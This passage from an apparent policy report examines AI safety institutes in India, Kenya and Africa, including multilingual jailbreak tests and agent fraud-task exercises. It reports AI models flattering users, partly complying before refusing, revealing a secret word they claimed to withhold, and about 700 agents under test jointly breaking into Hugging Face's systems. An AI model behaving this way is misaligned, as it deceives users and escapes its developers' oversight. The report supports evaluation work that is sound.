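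The Economic Survey, published in January 2026, calls for a stronger institute, though it is cautious about spending on AI as a whole. It argues that India would waste scarce capital, energy and computing power by chasing the largest models, and should build small, specialised ones on open foundations. On regulation, it recommends starting with coordination, then building capacity, and leaving binding rules until last. But it also compares AI to nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, and calls for institutions that constrain the technology as well as ones that promote it.

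They first demand that evaluation results be published, which they call a "non-negotiable condition" because developers know far more about their models than users do. They don't consider companies' own accounts sufficient, and cite assessments by AI Lab Watch, an independent group, which found that large developers obscured how they ran their safety tests and offered no public evidence for some of the safeguards they claimed. A "sovereign" institute, one that answers to India, would check the companies' accounts.

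The risks of engineered pathogens and of flattery by AI models both support a wider remit. Gene-editing kits are cheap and widely available, and the economists fear that someone without training could combine them with an advanced model to engineer a pathogen. On flattery, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that widely used models approved of what users said and did far more often than people would, even when the behaviour was unethical. Users trusted these models more and became less willing to put things right with other people. The economists point out that companies therefore have a commercial reason to leave the flattery in place.

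Testing AI models for flattery suits a developing country's institute better than testing them for dangerous biological knowledge. The biological tests require rare specialists and careful security, and the British have already done them. A team of psychologists and native speakers could test any public chatbot for flattery, and might well get different results in Hindi than in English.

The Survey recommends regular red-teaming and tests against realistic scenarios. It advises India to do this with the British and American institutes, jointly evaluating high-risk models and sharing computing power to avoid duplicating work. India's institute would begin with analysis and start testing in a later phase. This order is sensible for a small office, but it also means that the government's own economists did not expect much testing soon.

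They go beyond a technical role when they ask the institute to set strict limits on uses such as predictive policing, facial recognition and software that infers emotions. An institute can advise on such limits, but only a legislature or a regulator can impose them. If the institute started making rules, it would become what sceptics feared in 2024.

The Survey also proposes an AI Economic Council, unlike any rich country's institute, to manage the pace of AI adoption. India has a large workforce, mostly in informal jobs with little protection, and the economists worry that companies will replace people faster than the economy can find them other work. The council would require an assessment of the effect on jobs before a major deployment. It could sort uses of AI into ones to deploy now, pilot or defer, depending on whether the skills, data and laws were ready.

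This widens the meaning of safety to include livelihoods, which most safety institutes leave to other departments. The point is a serious one for a country like India, since losing a job without unemployment insurance can harm a family more than a biased chatbot can. But the council could only complement a testing body, not replace it. To decide that a hospital system was ready to deploy, its members would need to know how often the system made mistakes, which an economist's employment forecast cannot show. They would also have to predict which uses destroy jobs, something the Survey itself describes as highly uncertain.

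### What exists at the end of 2026

Official descriptions have been inconsistent about whether the institute exists yet. In January 2025 IndiaAI wrote that the institute would be set up, and the call for partners that May described it as established. The Economic Survey still called it "proposed" in January 2026. Two months later a government magazine, New India Samachar (2026), described it as already working to build trust in AI.

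According to Ease My Prep's summary, the July 2026 release said that the government had set up the institute. But two days later, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament in a written reply that the institute was still "being established", according to ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026). Lokmat Times reported that an earlier written reply had called it established.

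These statements are easier to reconcile if "established" means that the government has adopted a mandate, chosen a structure and invited partners, all of which it had done by the summer of 2025. The public evidence that the institute has its own experts, testing programme and published findings is weak. IndiaAI's description of the institute gives no staff numbers or budget. The Press Information Bureau's announcement of the second round lists the chosen proposals but no results, and the July 2026 summary mentions no completed model tests.

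The only firm budget figure is for the whole IndiaAI Mission. In March 2024 the cabinet allocated it ₹10,371.92 crore over five years, according to the Press Information Bureau. A crore is ten million, so this was about $1.25 billion at the time. SuperKalam's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026) attributes the entire sum to the safety pillar, but the money also has to cover chips, models, training and start-ups. The institute's share could be anywhere from a negligible amount to a respectable research budget.

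An October 2026 article in the Hindustan Times urged India to get an AI safety institute, which it defined as an organisation that tests models for risk and develops the science of measuring them. A ministry office that gives grants for deepfake detectors hardly fits that definition, even if it is called an institute. The government and its critics can therefore agree on the facts and still disagree about whether India has one.

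Ravindran and Joshi, who work in the field, made a similar complaint that September in *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire* (2026). They called the country's guidelines thoughtful but wanted "an operational layer of experts" whose daily job would be to measure, monitor and inspect. They were alarmed by an incident at a leading AI company, where about 700 AI agents under test had worked together to break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's openly available AI. The AI company did not fully understand what had happened until about two months later, and only with the help of Hugging Face's own disclosure.

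Ravindran and Joshi asked for independent checks on AI systems, different levels of access to them, and compulsory incident reporting. The cells could help with the checks, but they could not compel a foreign company to report an incident. That would require a law or an agreement with the developers.

Practitioners interviewed in Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) disagreed about regulation but agreed on the need for testing. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, of the Indian testing firm AiEnsured, wanted an independent regulator that could investigate incidents, order repairs and delay an unsafe release. He argued that tests must account for Indian languages, accents, castes, religions and income differences, even for foreign models. Chetan Mangalwedhe, the founder of TalentiFi-X, wanted voluntary rules for model developers and binding rules only for those who deploy AI in areas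 such as hiring and credit. He too thought that India needed the ability to test systems independently more urgently than another set of principles.

The amount of AI to test is growing quickly. According to Prasada's reply, there are 762 possible uses of AI across 62 ministries, and a workshop had helped departments plan for them. Even if most never get beyond a plan, 13 research projects cannot examine the rest. The reply also mentioned 58 new AI centres of excellence in the states. These might make good spokes, since a centre in Tamil Nadu is closer than New Delhi to the clinics and schools that will use the systems. ANI's account does not mention any link between the centres and the safety institute.

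### What India could do with access to restricted models

India has sought access to the American developers' restricted models, but the design of its institute would make that access hard to use. A developer that shares an unreleased model wants to know who can reach it and on which computers. Britain can offer one institution with vetted staff. India would have to either send the model to several university cells, each with its own security and students, or keep it at a hub that may not have the people to test it. The easiest solution would be to turn one or two trusted cells into secure laboratories, which would bring India's institute closer to the British design.

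The Economic Survey's insistence on publishing results might also stop developers from sharing unreleased models with India, since they usually do so on confidential terms. A reasonable compromise would be to delay publication until the company has fixed the fault. This problem does not arise with open-weight models or services already on sale, so India could publish those test results from the start.

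Joint testing with Britain or the United States would help India build skills, but Britain's own loss of access in 2026 shows that relying on it would be risky. India would need consent from its partner as well as from the developer.

In return, India can offer access to its market. About a billion people there have some form of broadband. The Survey argues that the state's best way to influence companies is to control things they want, such as government data and public contracts, and to provide these only to firms that meet its standards of accountability. The government could also require firms to cooperate with the safety institute, and a developer hoping to sell to 62 ministries would have a reason to agree. Smaller countries cannot offer as large a market, but they too can refuse to buy systems that their own testers have not been allowed to examine.

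## Kenya: joining shared international tests

Kenya has been a member of the international network of AI safety institutes since the network first met, unlike India, which funds safety research but is not a member. Kenya is still working out what to build domestically.

Kenya joined the shared tests through diplomacy. In March 2024 President William Ruto made Philip Thigo his special envoy on technology, with an office in both the presidency and the foreign affairs department, according to the policy journal InterMedia. Thigo represented Kenya in San Francisco that November at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reported that Kenya was the only African country to join. Digital Watch listed Kenya among the countries that had announced an institute, but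 the plan was still vague. The national AI strategy of March 2025 said only that Kenya might develop a "national AI risk and safety institute", according to *Kenya's Efforts in AI and Implementation Plan* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In their founding mission statement, published by Canada's ISED as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, the members said they wanted countries "at all stages of development" to share the benefits of AI. They now have the narrower purpose of agreeing on sound ways to measure what advanced AI can do. Britain has coordinated the work since December 2025, according to the UK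 government. In 2026 the members met in Seoul and finished their first guidance for outside testers, which covers choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and getting a model to perform at its best.

At home, Kenya has so far produced more policy than testing capacity. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Cabinet set up a standing committee on 30 June 2026 to coordinate the ministries on AI. An AI Bill and a draft data governance policy are also advancing, and CIPIT warns that the texts may be inconsistent with each other. The committee drafting a national AI policy had hoped to finish by June, according to iAfrica, but the digital economy ministry opened a two-week consultation on the draft on 21 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*.

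That draft would create a Kenya AI Safety Institute. Techpoint Africa describes it as an independent technical centre that would test and attack models, build benchmarks and track incidents. The institute would also check high-risk systems for bias, security and ethical compliance before wide deployment, according to The Star (2026), a Kenyan newspaper. It would therefore both evaluate models and conduct audits, which is more than the British institute attempts.

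The network's reports already credit a "Kenya AISI", though the name seems to refer to a working group of specialists that the government has not yet turned into a full institution. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that the Kenya AISI has a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years, but found no public record of it having its own computing power.

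### Singapore's part in the tests

Thigo counted Kenya as the network's only "Global South" member when he spoke in New Delhi in February 2026. Some counts also include Singapore, which is a high-income country. He also doubted that the usual division between North and South meant much in AI, since "the global north of artificial intelligence is two countries and a few companies". Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South* records his remarks.

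Singapore matters to Kenya mainly as an organiser. It created its institute by giving a new role to an existing research body, the Digital Trust Centre, which had a $50 million grant from 2022, according to Digital Watch. GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives* notes that Singapore co-leads the network's work on testing. Only Singapore and Britain have led and run tests in all three of the network's published joint exercises. The table follows Adan and colleagues, who used the reports to establish what each member had done.

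| Exercise | Subject | Who ran the main tests | Kenya's recorded part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Benchmarks, including one in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore | None |
| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | Singapore; Britain | Judging and analysing answers in Kiswahili |
| July 2025 | AI agents: data leaks and fraud; cybersecurity | Singapore; Britain | Ten new tasks; translation, judging and analysis |

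The organisers ran the pilot to learn how to conduct a test together, Singapore AISI explains, although they knew that models had nearly mastered two of the three benchmarks. The American team ran the 14-language benchmark and found that the model tested, Meta's Llama 3.1, did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. The pilot report does not mention any African institute taking part in that analysis.

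### Ten languages, two models

Companies build and test most of their safeguards in English. In February 2025 the members tested whether those safeguards also held in other languages. They tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili (Swahili), Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how they did it. Every member except the United States signed the report.

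The full set contained 699 prompts from three existing collections. Jailbreaking attempts, which try to get a model to break its rules, made up 251 of them. The rest concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime such as money laundering, and infringement of copyright and other intellectual property. Some were harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones.

All the prompts were initially in English. The institutes translated them using both people and machines, and native speakers checked the results. Translators had to leave personal names, numbers, computer code and deliberate gibberish unchanged, and keep technical terms in English unless they were sure of the official equivalent. These rules kept the versions comparable but made some prompts odd. One collection came from Japan, so a Telugu prompt asked whether a man in Yokohama was somebody's biological parent. Vij and colleagues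 admit that foreign names can weaken a test by mixing languages, and they recommend rewriting prompts for each culture.

Singapore ran the prompts on both models using Moonshot, a free testing toolkit. A third model then assessed whether each answer was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, and whether it was a refusal. Reviewers at the institutes assessed the same answers in their own languages, using a guide that Singapore had written. Where they disagreed with the third model, the reviewers' verdict counted.

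Averaged across the languages, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable. Both models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but no language fell more than about 10 to 15 per cent behind. Surprisingly, the English safeguards for privacy were weaker than those in several other languages.

Jailbreaking was the most successful type of attack. In Kiswahili, Japanese and Korean, at least one of the two models handled only about half of the jailbreak attempts acceptably. In Kiswahili, the models also differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category. The testers ran most languages only once and had few reviewers, so small differences mean little, but a 31-point gap is much harder to attribute to chance.

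### What Kiswahili speakers noticed

The Kenyan team judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the chapter about them. They found that some models explained part of what was requested before refusing. When asked for illegal instructions, one model gave some of the steps and only then mentioned that the activity was against the law. Another answer included a secret word while stating that the word would not be revealed. Models sometimes clearly refused a prompt in English but partly helped with the same prompt in Kiswahili.

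In many languages, the automatic judge often passed answers because they began with a warning, even though harmful advice followed. It could also miss a plain refusal, such as a Kiswahili answer that began "Samahani, siwezi..." ("Sorry, I can't...").

It is less clear how often this happened. The judge's assessments differed from those of human reviewers more than 5 per cent of the time in six languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9 per cent) and Telugu (15 per cent), but Kiswahili was not one of the six. Yet the Kenyan reviewers reported that the judge had counted significantly more answers as refusals than they had. These findings are easiest to reconcile if the published rate covers only whether an answer was acceptable. In any case, automatic judges do not always perform worst in languages with little written material online, and rich countries need local reviewers too.

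Many Kiswahili answers were poor. The models switched to English, repeated the question or answered a different one. When a prompt asked what to do after someone had hacked an online tax account, the model explained how to view the account's transactions, which would help neither a criminal nor the victim. Safety measures can make such a model look better than it is, because nonsensical answers are rarely dangerous. The reviewer of the Telugu answers for Canada's institute had the same concern.

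Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave a more serious example at the New Delhi meeting where Thigo spoke. A midwife who hears "waters have broken" understands that a woman may be about to give birth, but Sibande said that the equivalent expression in local languages literally means "thrown away water". A health chatbot that translated the message word for word could treat it as a remark about housework and fail to send the woman to a clinic. Sibande offered this as an illustration, not a test result. The ten-language exercise could easily have missed this kind of failure, because most of its prompts came from people trying to misuse a model, and this woman is only asking for help.

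### Fraud tasks for AI agents

Kenya did more in the third exercise, five months later. This exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The Kenyan team wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing (tricking people into giving away information such as passwords) and impersonation, along with the tools for those tasks. Kenya and France were the only members not leading the exercise that contributed new tasks. Kenya also translated the data into Kiswahili, judged the results and helped to analyse the cybersecurity tests.

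Adan and colleagues report that the automatic scorers did much worse this time, disagreeing with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on which model did the scoring. In most categories of risk, disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. An agent's long trail of actions is probably harder to judge than a single answer. Companies are now selling agents that can send email and spend money, so an institute with Kiswahili-speaking reviewers has most to offer in testing agents.

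Hindi and Telugu were among the languages that the scorers handled worst, and because India was not in the network, no Indian institute was there to check the scoring. In the earlier exercise, one native speaker at the Canadian institute had judged all the Telugu answers, although tens of millions of people in southern India speak the language.

### The price of a cheap seat

Kenya's contribution was inexpensive by the standards of the field. Four Kenyans are credited in the report on each of the last two exercises, a small fraction of the British institute's staff. Kenya did not need its own chips, a secure laboratory or a developer's permission. Its specialists learned to run careful evaluations, and within half a year they moved from judging other people's prompts to writing their own. Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, also joined the same working group as Britain and Japan, which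 few other ways of spending four salaries would have achieved.

Adan and colleagues are much less impressed. They distinguish the power to decide what to test from control of the computers, money and model access that a test needs. In their view, Kenya had neither in the language exercise, and in the exercise on agents it had some power to decide what to test but no control of the resources. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. They therefore classify both exercises as "extractive collaboration", the same category as a Spanish study in which African hospitals supplied ultrasound scans and researchers in Barcelona did the analysis.

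That label seems too harsh for the exercise on agents. The Kenyan team chose a problem, wrote the tasks and signed the report, whereas the African doctors in the Spanish study were credited only with collecting images. Poverty doesn't fully explain the division of labour, because Canada could easily pay for computers but is not recorded as running a model in any of the exercises. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen a specialised role, and that the reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did.

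Their argument about who sets the agenda is stronger. A Kenyan institute choosing its own tests would probably not have devoted 100 prompts to intellectual property. The Kenyan government's priority seems to be children. Kenya is working with Australia, Britain and other countries on a declaration about AI safety, and Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reports a particular focus on protecting children. None of the five categories in the language exercise dealt specifically with children. The tests included a Kenyan form of fraud only once Kenyans were writing some of the tasks.

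Kenya also depends on other members to organise the exercises. Adan and colleagues searched in October 2026 and found no exercise published after July 2025. A team whose main activity is taking part in joint tests has little to do when the organisers switch to writing guidance. New models keep being released in the meantime, and both models tested in the language exercise date from 2024.

The obvious remedy is for Kenya to run some tests itself, and it could start by repeating the language exercise. Adan and colleagues found no documented right for Kenya to do so, but it hardly needs one, because the models are free to download and the prompts and testing software are public. The team lacks a suitable computer, but it could rent one.

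Smaller models can be tested with even fewer resources. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a small version of Llama 3.1 with 100 harmful requests in English, Swahili, Yoruba, Hindi, Bengali and Tagalog. The test took about two hours on an ordinary Apple computer. The researchers had to discard the quarter of the requests that concerned copyright, because the model could recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones, so its inability to comply looked like caution. They used software to translate the requests and judge the responses. A Kenyan team could repeat the test with people doing both, and would probably get a more reliable result for Swahili.

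Two African groups offer precedents. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, ran its own study of speech recognition in Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. The Hewlett Foundation, an American charity, paid for the study's 20 or so hours on advanced chips. Adan and colleagues rate Sunbird's independence as high because no technology company could cut off its access to the chips, though it will need another grant to continue. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, designed a benchmark in six African languages but tested commercial models with free credits from OpenAI, which the company could stop providing. Money constrains both groups, but Sunbird's arrangement leaves it freer to criticise.

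In September 2026, Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI, research and applications, according to *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026). Days earlier, the company had named Kenya in a report on threats. Such an agreement could help Kenyan specialists get access to models they cannot download, but the terms would have to let them publish what they find.

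### Whether the results changed anything

There is no public sign that either developer changed a model because of the Kiswahili results. Vij and colleagues gave developers general lessons, such as adding material written in local languages to their training and tests, and said their detailed examples could help. But they described their findings as indicative and said their main aim was to improve methods. Safeguards in other languages may well have improved for different reasons. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* credits developers' own multilingual safety training since 2023, and the model it tested came out before the language exercise.

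Political pressure may have achieved more. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading AI companies promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop benchmarks in more languages. Abhishek Singh, who leads India's AI mission, said there that testers still assess most models mainly in English. The joint exercises gave governments evidence for that complaint. However, the promises are voluntary, and nobody has shown that the exercises prompted them.

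Kenyan decisions based on the results are equally hard to find, partly because of how the network published them. The report identifies the two systems only as Model A and Model B, so a Kenyan hospital choosing between them cannot learn from it which one did up to 31 points worse in Kiswahili. The Kenyan reviewers may know, and if they do, telling their own ministries would be the easiest useful thing they could do.

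Membership may have influenced Kenya more than any one finding. The 2025 strategy treated a safety institute as a possibility, while the 2026 draft policy names it and lists its tasks. Kenyan specialists have already practised several of these tasks in the joint exercises. The draft would also create a public register of the AI systems that government bodies use and require independent audits of high-risk ones. Both would give the specialists something to test that matters directly to Kenyans.

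The AI Security Institute summarises sensible advice from France's institute for testers with limited resources. It says they should first establish who will use a result and what finding would change that person's decision, then start with a light test and go deeper only if it reveals something. For Kenya this might mean picking one chatbot from the register, asking it a few hundred questions in Kiswahili and Sheng, the slang young people use in Nairobi, and giving the answers to the official responsible for renewing its contract. This test would not need Singapore's platform or the network's agreement, and the four people who worked on the joint exercises already know how to do most of it.

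## A proposed African institute: pooling staff and money

Kenya joined the shared tests with about four specialists, more than many African governments could easily spare. They could share one institute instead. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) proposes a five-part plan that includes an African AI Safety Institute. The other parts are an early warning system for AI-generated disinformation, public education about AI, a yearly African Union forum, and a policy of putting the human rights of the most vulnerable people first.

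The institute would test AI models developed in Africa, research the risks of AI there and work out policies to reduce them. Universities and civil society groups would help it find problems and try out solutions. It would also set up local teams for particular problems, such as attempts to manipulate public opinion, help national regulators gain skills, and argue for African priorities abroad. Segun and colleagues also want it to get enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.

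Locally developed models are the easiest to test, because their developers are nearby and would welcome a body that could vouch for them. But testing only those models would miss most of the AI that Africans use. Segun and colleagues blame many failures on foreign models trained mainly on American and European data. A small institute would probably protect more people by testing one popular American or Chinese chatbot in Hausa than by testing ten start-ups' models.

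Segun and colleagues don't name a host for the institute, estimate its budget or say who would pay. They give it no legal authority, so it presumably could not demand a model from a developer or inspect a ministry's software without permission. They are more specific about the forum, which would belong to the African Union Commission, include all 55 member states and have a first mandate of at least ten years. It would publish an annual report on AI risks and incidents, draft model regulations and negotiate with technology companies for all its members. The African Union had already called for a yearly safety conference in its 2024 AI strategy, which may be why the forum is more fully developed than the institute.

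### Early warning in 25 languages

The early warning system would look for deepfakes and coordinated disinformation on social media, messaging services and radio. It would combine detection software with local people's knowledge, and warn journalists, community peacebuilders and the authorities. Test sets in more than 25 African languages would measure its accuracy and fairness in each.

African countries have good reason to want such a system. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and automated accounts spread false stories that worsened ethnic tensions. At a meeting described in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026), Jonathan Shock, a University of Cape Town professor who co-wrote the plan, named election disinformation as an immediate risk.

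However, software that scans messages for inflammatory claims can also find a government's critics. Segun and colleagues note that many African leaders do not tolerate opposition and that Nigeria's government sought the ability to delete hostile posts on Twitter, but they don't say who would control the warning system. Restricting it to public posts and sending journalists the same warnings the police receive would reduce the danger but not remove it.

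The test sets carry much less risk, but members would have to choose which languages to cover. Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane, a community of African researchers, works on only 50 of them, its languages director, Chenai Chair, said at a New Delhi meeting recorded by Digital Watch. Starting with the 25 most widely spoken languages would reach a disproportionately large share of people. It would also favour languages that companies already find profitable, and Segun and colleagues fear that focusing on such languages will create new linguistic hierarchies.

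Public education would include free online courses, school lessons and campaigns. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes a survey of 3,095 South Africans in which about two-thirds had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. The center, where several of the plan's authors work, offered 200 places on its first free online course but admitted more than 1,000 people. This clearly shows demand, though people who sign up for an online course are seldom those who know least about the subject.

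### How the index counts activity

Segun and colleagues support their plan with data from the center's own Global Index on Responsible AI, which covers 19 subjects in 138 countries. Only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed, or 26.8 per cent, showed any activity on the safety, accuracy and reliability of AI. Africa had the lowest average score of any region on this subject.

The index counted a country as active if it found evidence of a government framework, government action or work by organisations outside government. A country could therefore qualify even if its government had done nothing. Kenya was the only African country with evidence of all three, and its framework was a digital masterplan that only called for a future AI plan to ensure safety. The count of 11 therefore overstates how many countries can test AI.

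The figure was also old by the time Segun and colleagues used it. Researchers had collected the evidence between November 2021 and November 2023, before South Africa's 2024 draft AI policy framework and Kenya's entry into the international network. The center planned to publish a second edition in July 2026, with more than 100,000 pieces of data.

Segun and colleagues also point out that Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers and about 2 per cent of its data centres. They say this makes it difficult for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models. However, a shared institute could rent machines, as a national one could.

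A continental institute would also face the same competition for staff from richer countries. Segun and colleagues note that Africans living abroad and organisations outside government already do much of the work on AI safety in Africa. The institute could give some of those living abroad a reason to return, but it could also hire away a small country's only specialist.

### A taskforce under the Africa AI Council

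*Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo, 2025) made a smaller proposal three months before the August plan. Wiaterek and Abungu also helped write the August plan, so the two proposals are not really rivals. The smaller one relies on the Africa AI Council. Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries that promotes digital development, started the council, and governments and other delegates endorsed it at a summit in Kigali in April 2025.

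The council would first bring together a working group of African experts who already study AI safety. They would agree on a common position on AI risks and represent the continent in international discussions, including those held by the network of institutes, where Kenya speaks only for itself. The council would then create a permanent taskforce to check that AI models in use meet its safety standards and to research how AI's risks differ between countries. It would also help governments set up their own units. As those units gained experience, the taskforce would become a forum for them to share what they had learned.

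This design is cheaper to start than an institute, since the experts and the council already exist. Wiaterek and colleagues suggest building on groups such as the ILINA Program and the Wits MIND Institute in Johannesburg. But they too leave open who would host the taskforce, how independent it would be, and how it would recruit.

The council may also be an awkward parent body for the taskforce. Smart Africa's director general wants it to help Africa use AI to transform its economies, and Wiaterek and colleagues expect it to avoid positions that favour heavy regulation. If the taskforce found a serious fault in a popular farming app, it would embarrass an industry that the council was trying to build. India's institute has the same difficulty with the models that its parent body funds.

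Wiaterek and colleagues' main argument for a regional taskforce was that it could protect people during the one to two years or longer that national plans for governing AI often take. There is no public sign that the council had set up either group by late 2026. In those 19 months Rwanda approved a national AI agency, Namibia opened an institute and Kenya drafted plans for one. None of these is yet a proven testing body, but national governments have moved faster than the council.

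### A network of researchers

Researchers can also pool their work without waiting for governments. In February 2026, a group launched the Global South AI Safety Research Network in New Delhi, under the name Global South Network for Trustworthy AI. The Global Center on AI Governance lists 15 member organisations, including Masakhane, the University of Pretoria's AI Initiative, India's Digital Futures Lab and ITS Rio in Brazil. One member, Cognizant AI Lab, belongs to a large technology company.

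Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab said at the launch that many poorer countries were unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. The network plans five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages
- a classification of AI's harms to women and other gender-related harms, for use in reporting incidents
- guidelines for governments buying AI
- better methods of evaluation, including ways to study effects on jobs
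- tests of whether AI tools give doctors the health information they need

The purchasing guidelines may be the most useful of these, because a health ministry could write them into its next contract without a new law. The health tests come close to an audit of a deployed system, although the network has no right to see a hospital's records. A company can also ignore the results, and Amir Banifatemi, Cognizant's chief responsible AI officer, complained at the launch that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

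Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras pointed out that several networks were starting at once, in Africa, in China and through the United Nations, and he wanted them to coordinate instead of competing. Africa has few AI safety specialists, and they will get less testing done if each of them sits on several committees.

### What pooling would save

The financial case for sharing an institute is strong. Ten researchers on British pay would cost about £1 million a year. Split equally among Smart Africa's 40 members, that is about £26,000 each, a quarter of one researcher's salary. Poorer members would no doubt pay less and richer ones more, but the sum is small for almost any government.

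Members would also avoid writing the same tests twice. Hausa is spoken in both Nigeria and Niger, and Swahili in Kenya, Tanzania and several other countries, so one set of questions in each language can serve all the countries that share it. Members would need to pay only once for the software, reviewer training and most of the prompts.

Reviewers must judge each language separately, but this takes a modest amount of time. The ten-language exercise that Kenya joined used 699 prompts. At two minutes an answer, a native speaker would need about 23 hours to judge one model's answers in one language. Covering 25 languages would take fewer than 600 hours, though translating the prompts well would take longer. An institute could repeat such a test for each important new model.

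Bargaining power is harder to share. A developer can ignore a request from Malawi more easily than one from 55 countries, so Segun and colleagues want the forum to negotiate for all its members. But the threat of losing those markets works only if members will refuse a product together, and nothing in the plan would stop a member from making its own deal. In 2024 Microsoft and G42, a technology company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya. A government that expects an investment on that scale has a strong reason to stay out of a joint boycott.

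The market is also smaller than Africa's population suggests. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) puts internet use in Africa at 37 per cent, against 67 per cent worldwide. African governments would therefore do better to start with requests that developers can easily meet, such as test results in major African languages and a named contact to whom testers can report faults. Each government could put the same requests in its own contracts, which would give them all some bargaining power without a treaty.

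### What members would have to agree on

Any of Africa's 55 governments might want to host the institute, and in Germany alone four cities are competing to host the national one. The African Union's headquarters in Addis Ababa would be the neutral choice and would give the institute official standing. But Segun and colleagues recall a 2020 report that China had spied on the headquarters through the building's security cameras, which China denied. A developer asked to share an unreleased model would want to know the building was secure.

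A university would be freer to criticise governments and already has laboratories and students. Its researchers could test any public chatbot, but a ministry could refuse them access to its own systems. Members could agree in advance to give the institute that access. This agreement would probably take longer to negotiate than the budget.

They would then have to agree on what to study. Segun and colleagues define AI safety broadly, and ten people could not cover all the risks they list, which range from drones and armed groups in the Sahel to lost call-centre jobs and electronic waste in Ghana. Some members would also want the institute to leave certain systems alone. In Uganda, the police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, while activists feared the government would use the cameras against its opponents. An institute that put the rights of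 the most vulnerable first would have to examine those cameras, even if the Ugandan government helped fund the institute.

The institute would also need national authorities to act on most of its findings. Segun and colleagues count 36 African countries with data protection laws and 39 with laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime, but they say the data protection laws are weakly enforced and predatory lenders take advantage of this. If the institute found that a lending app sold in six countries was misusing borrowers' data, each country's regulator would have to investigate the app separately, and a country without a data protection law might have nobody to do it. The African Union could not use its AI strategy to order them to act, because the strategy is, as Okolo and Raji describe it, non-binding guidance.

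Security findings have a more obvious recipient. Some African countries already have computer incident response teams, which deal with cyberattacks and could act on a warning about a new model's hacking ability. For other findings, each member could name an office that must reply in writing within a fixed time. This would show which regulators had done nothing, though it would not force them to act.

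A smaller group of countries could settle these questions more easily. Five governments that share a language and have working regulators would each pay about £210,000 for the same ten researchers, eight times what each would pay in a group of 40. That is still far cheaper than running five separate institutes, and the five might have a shared institute running years earlier than a group of 40 would. They could publish their tests for the rest of the continent and let other countries join once they had a regulator able to respond.

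### What donors and governments have funded

There is no public sign that African governments have founded or funded the continental institute or its early warning system. Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) noted on 17 September that the continent still had no dedicated centre for AI safety. Eleven days later, the University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security (Julius, *UCT leads global conversation on AI safety*, 2025).

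The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security is the closest existing body to the proposed institute. Its leaders, Rachel Adams and Jonathan Shock, helped write the plan. According to AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* (2025), Canada's International Development Research Centre and Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office support the Hub. Their multi-year grant gives it time to train people, but also gives two rich countries some influence over African research.

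So far the Hub resembles a university research centre more than a testing body. In a major current project, its researchers meet community organisations to classify and record the harms that AI causes women and girls, such as fake sexual images. An institute that mainly tested models would probably miss many of these harms, since the victims may never use the model. But the Hub has no authority over governments or companies, and its partners describe its work as research, policy development and training.

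Several new African bodies have similar names and overlapping roles. The table draws on the sources above, Whitehead (for Namibia), Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*, and allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* (2026).

| Body | Start | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Africa AI Council | April 2025 | Coordinating national AI strategies |
| African Union advisory group on AI | By August 2025 | Advice on peace, security and governance |
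| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | September 2025 | Research, policy and training |
| Namibia's National AI Institute | September 2026 | National body under the state research commission |
| Africa Public Interest AI Council | 2026 | Advising governments on AI rules |
| Eswatini's AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence | October 2026 | Training, certification and a proposed laboratory |

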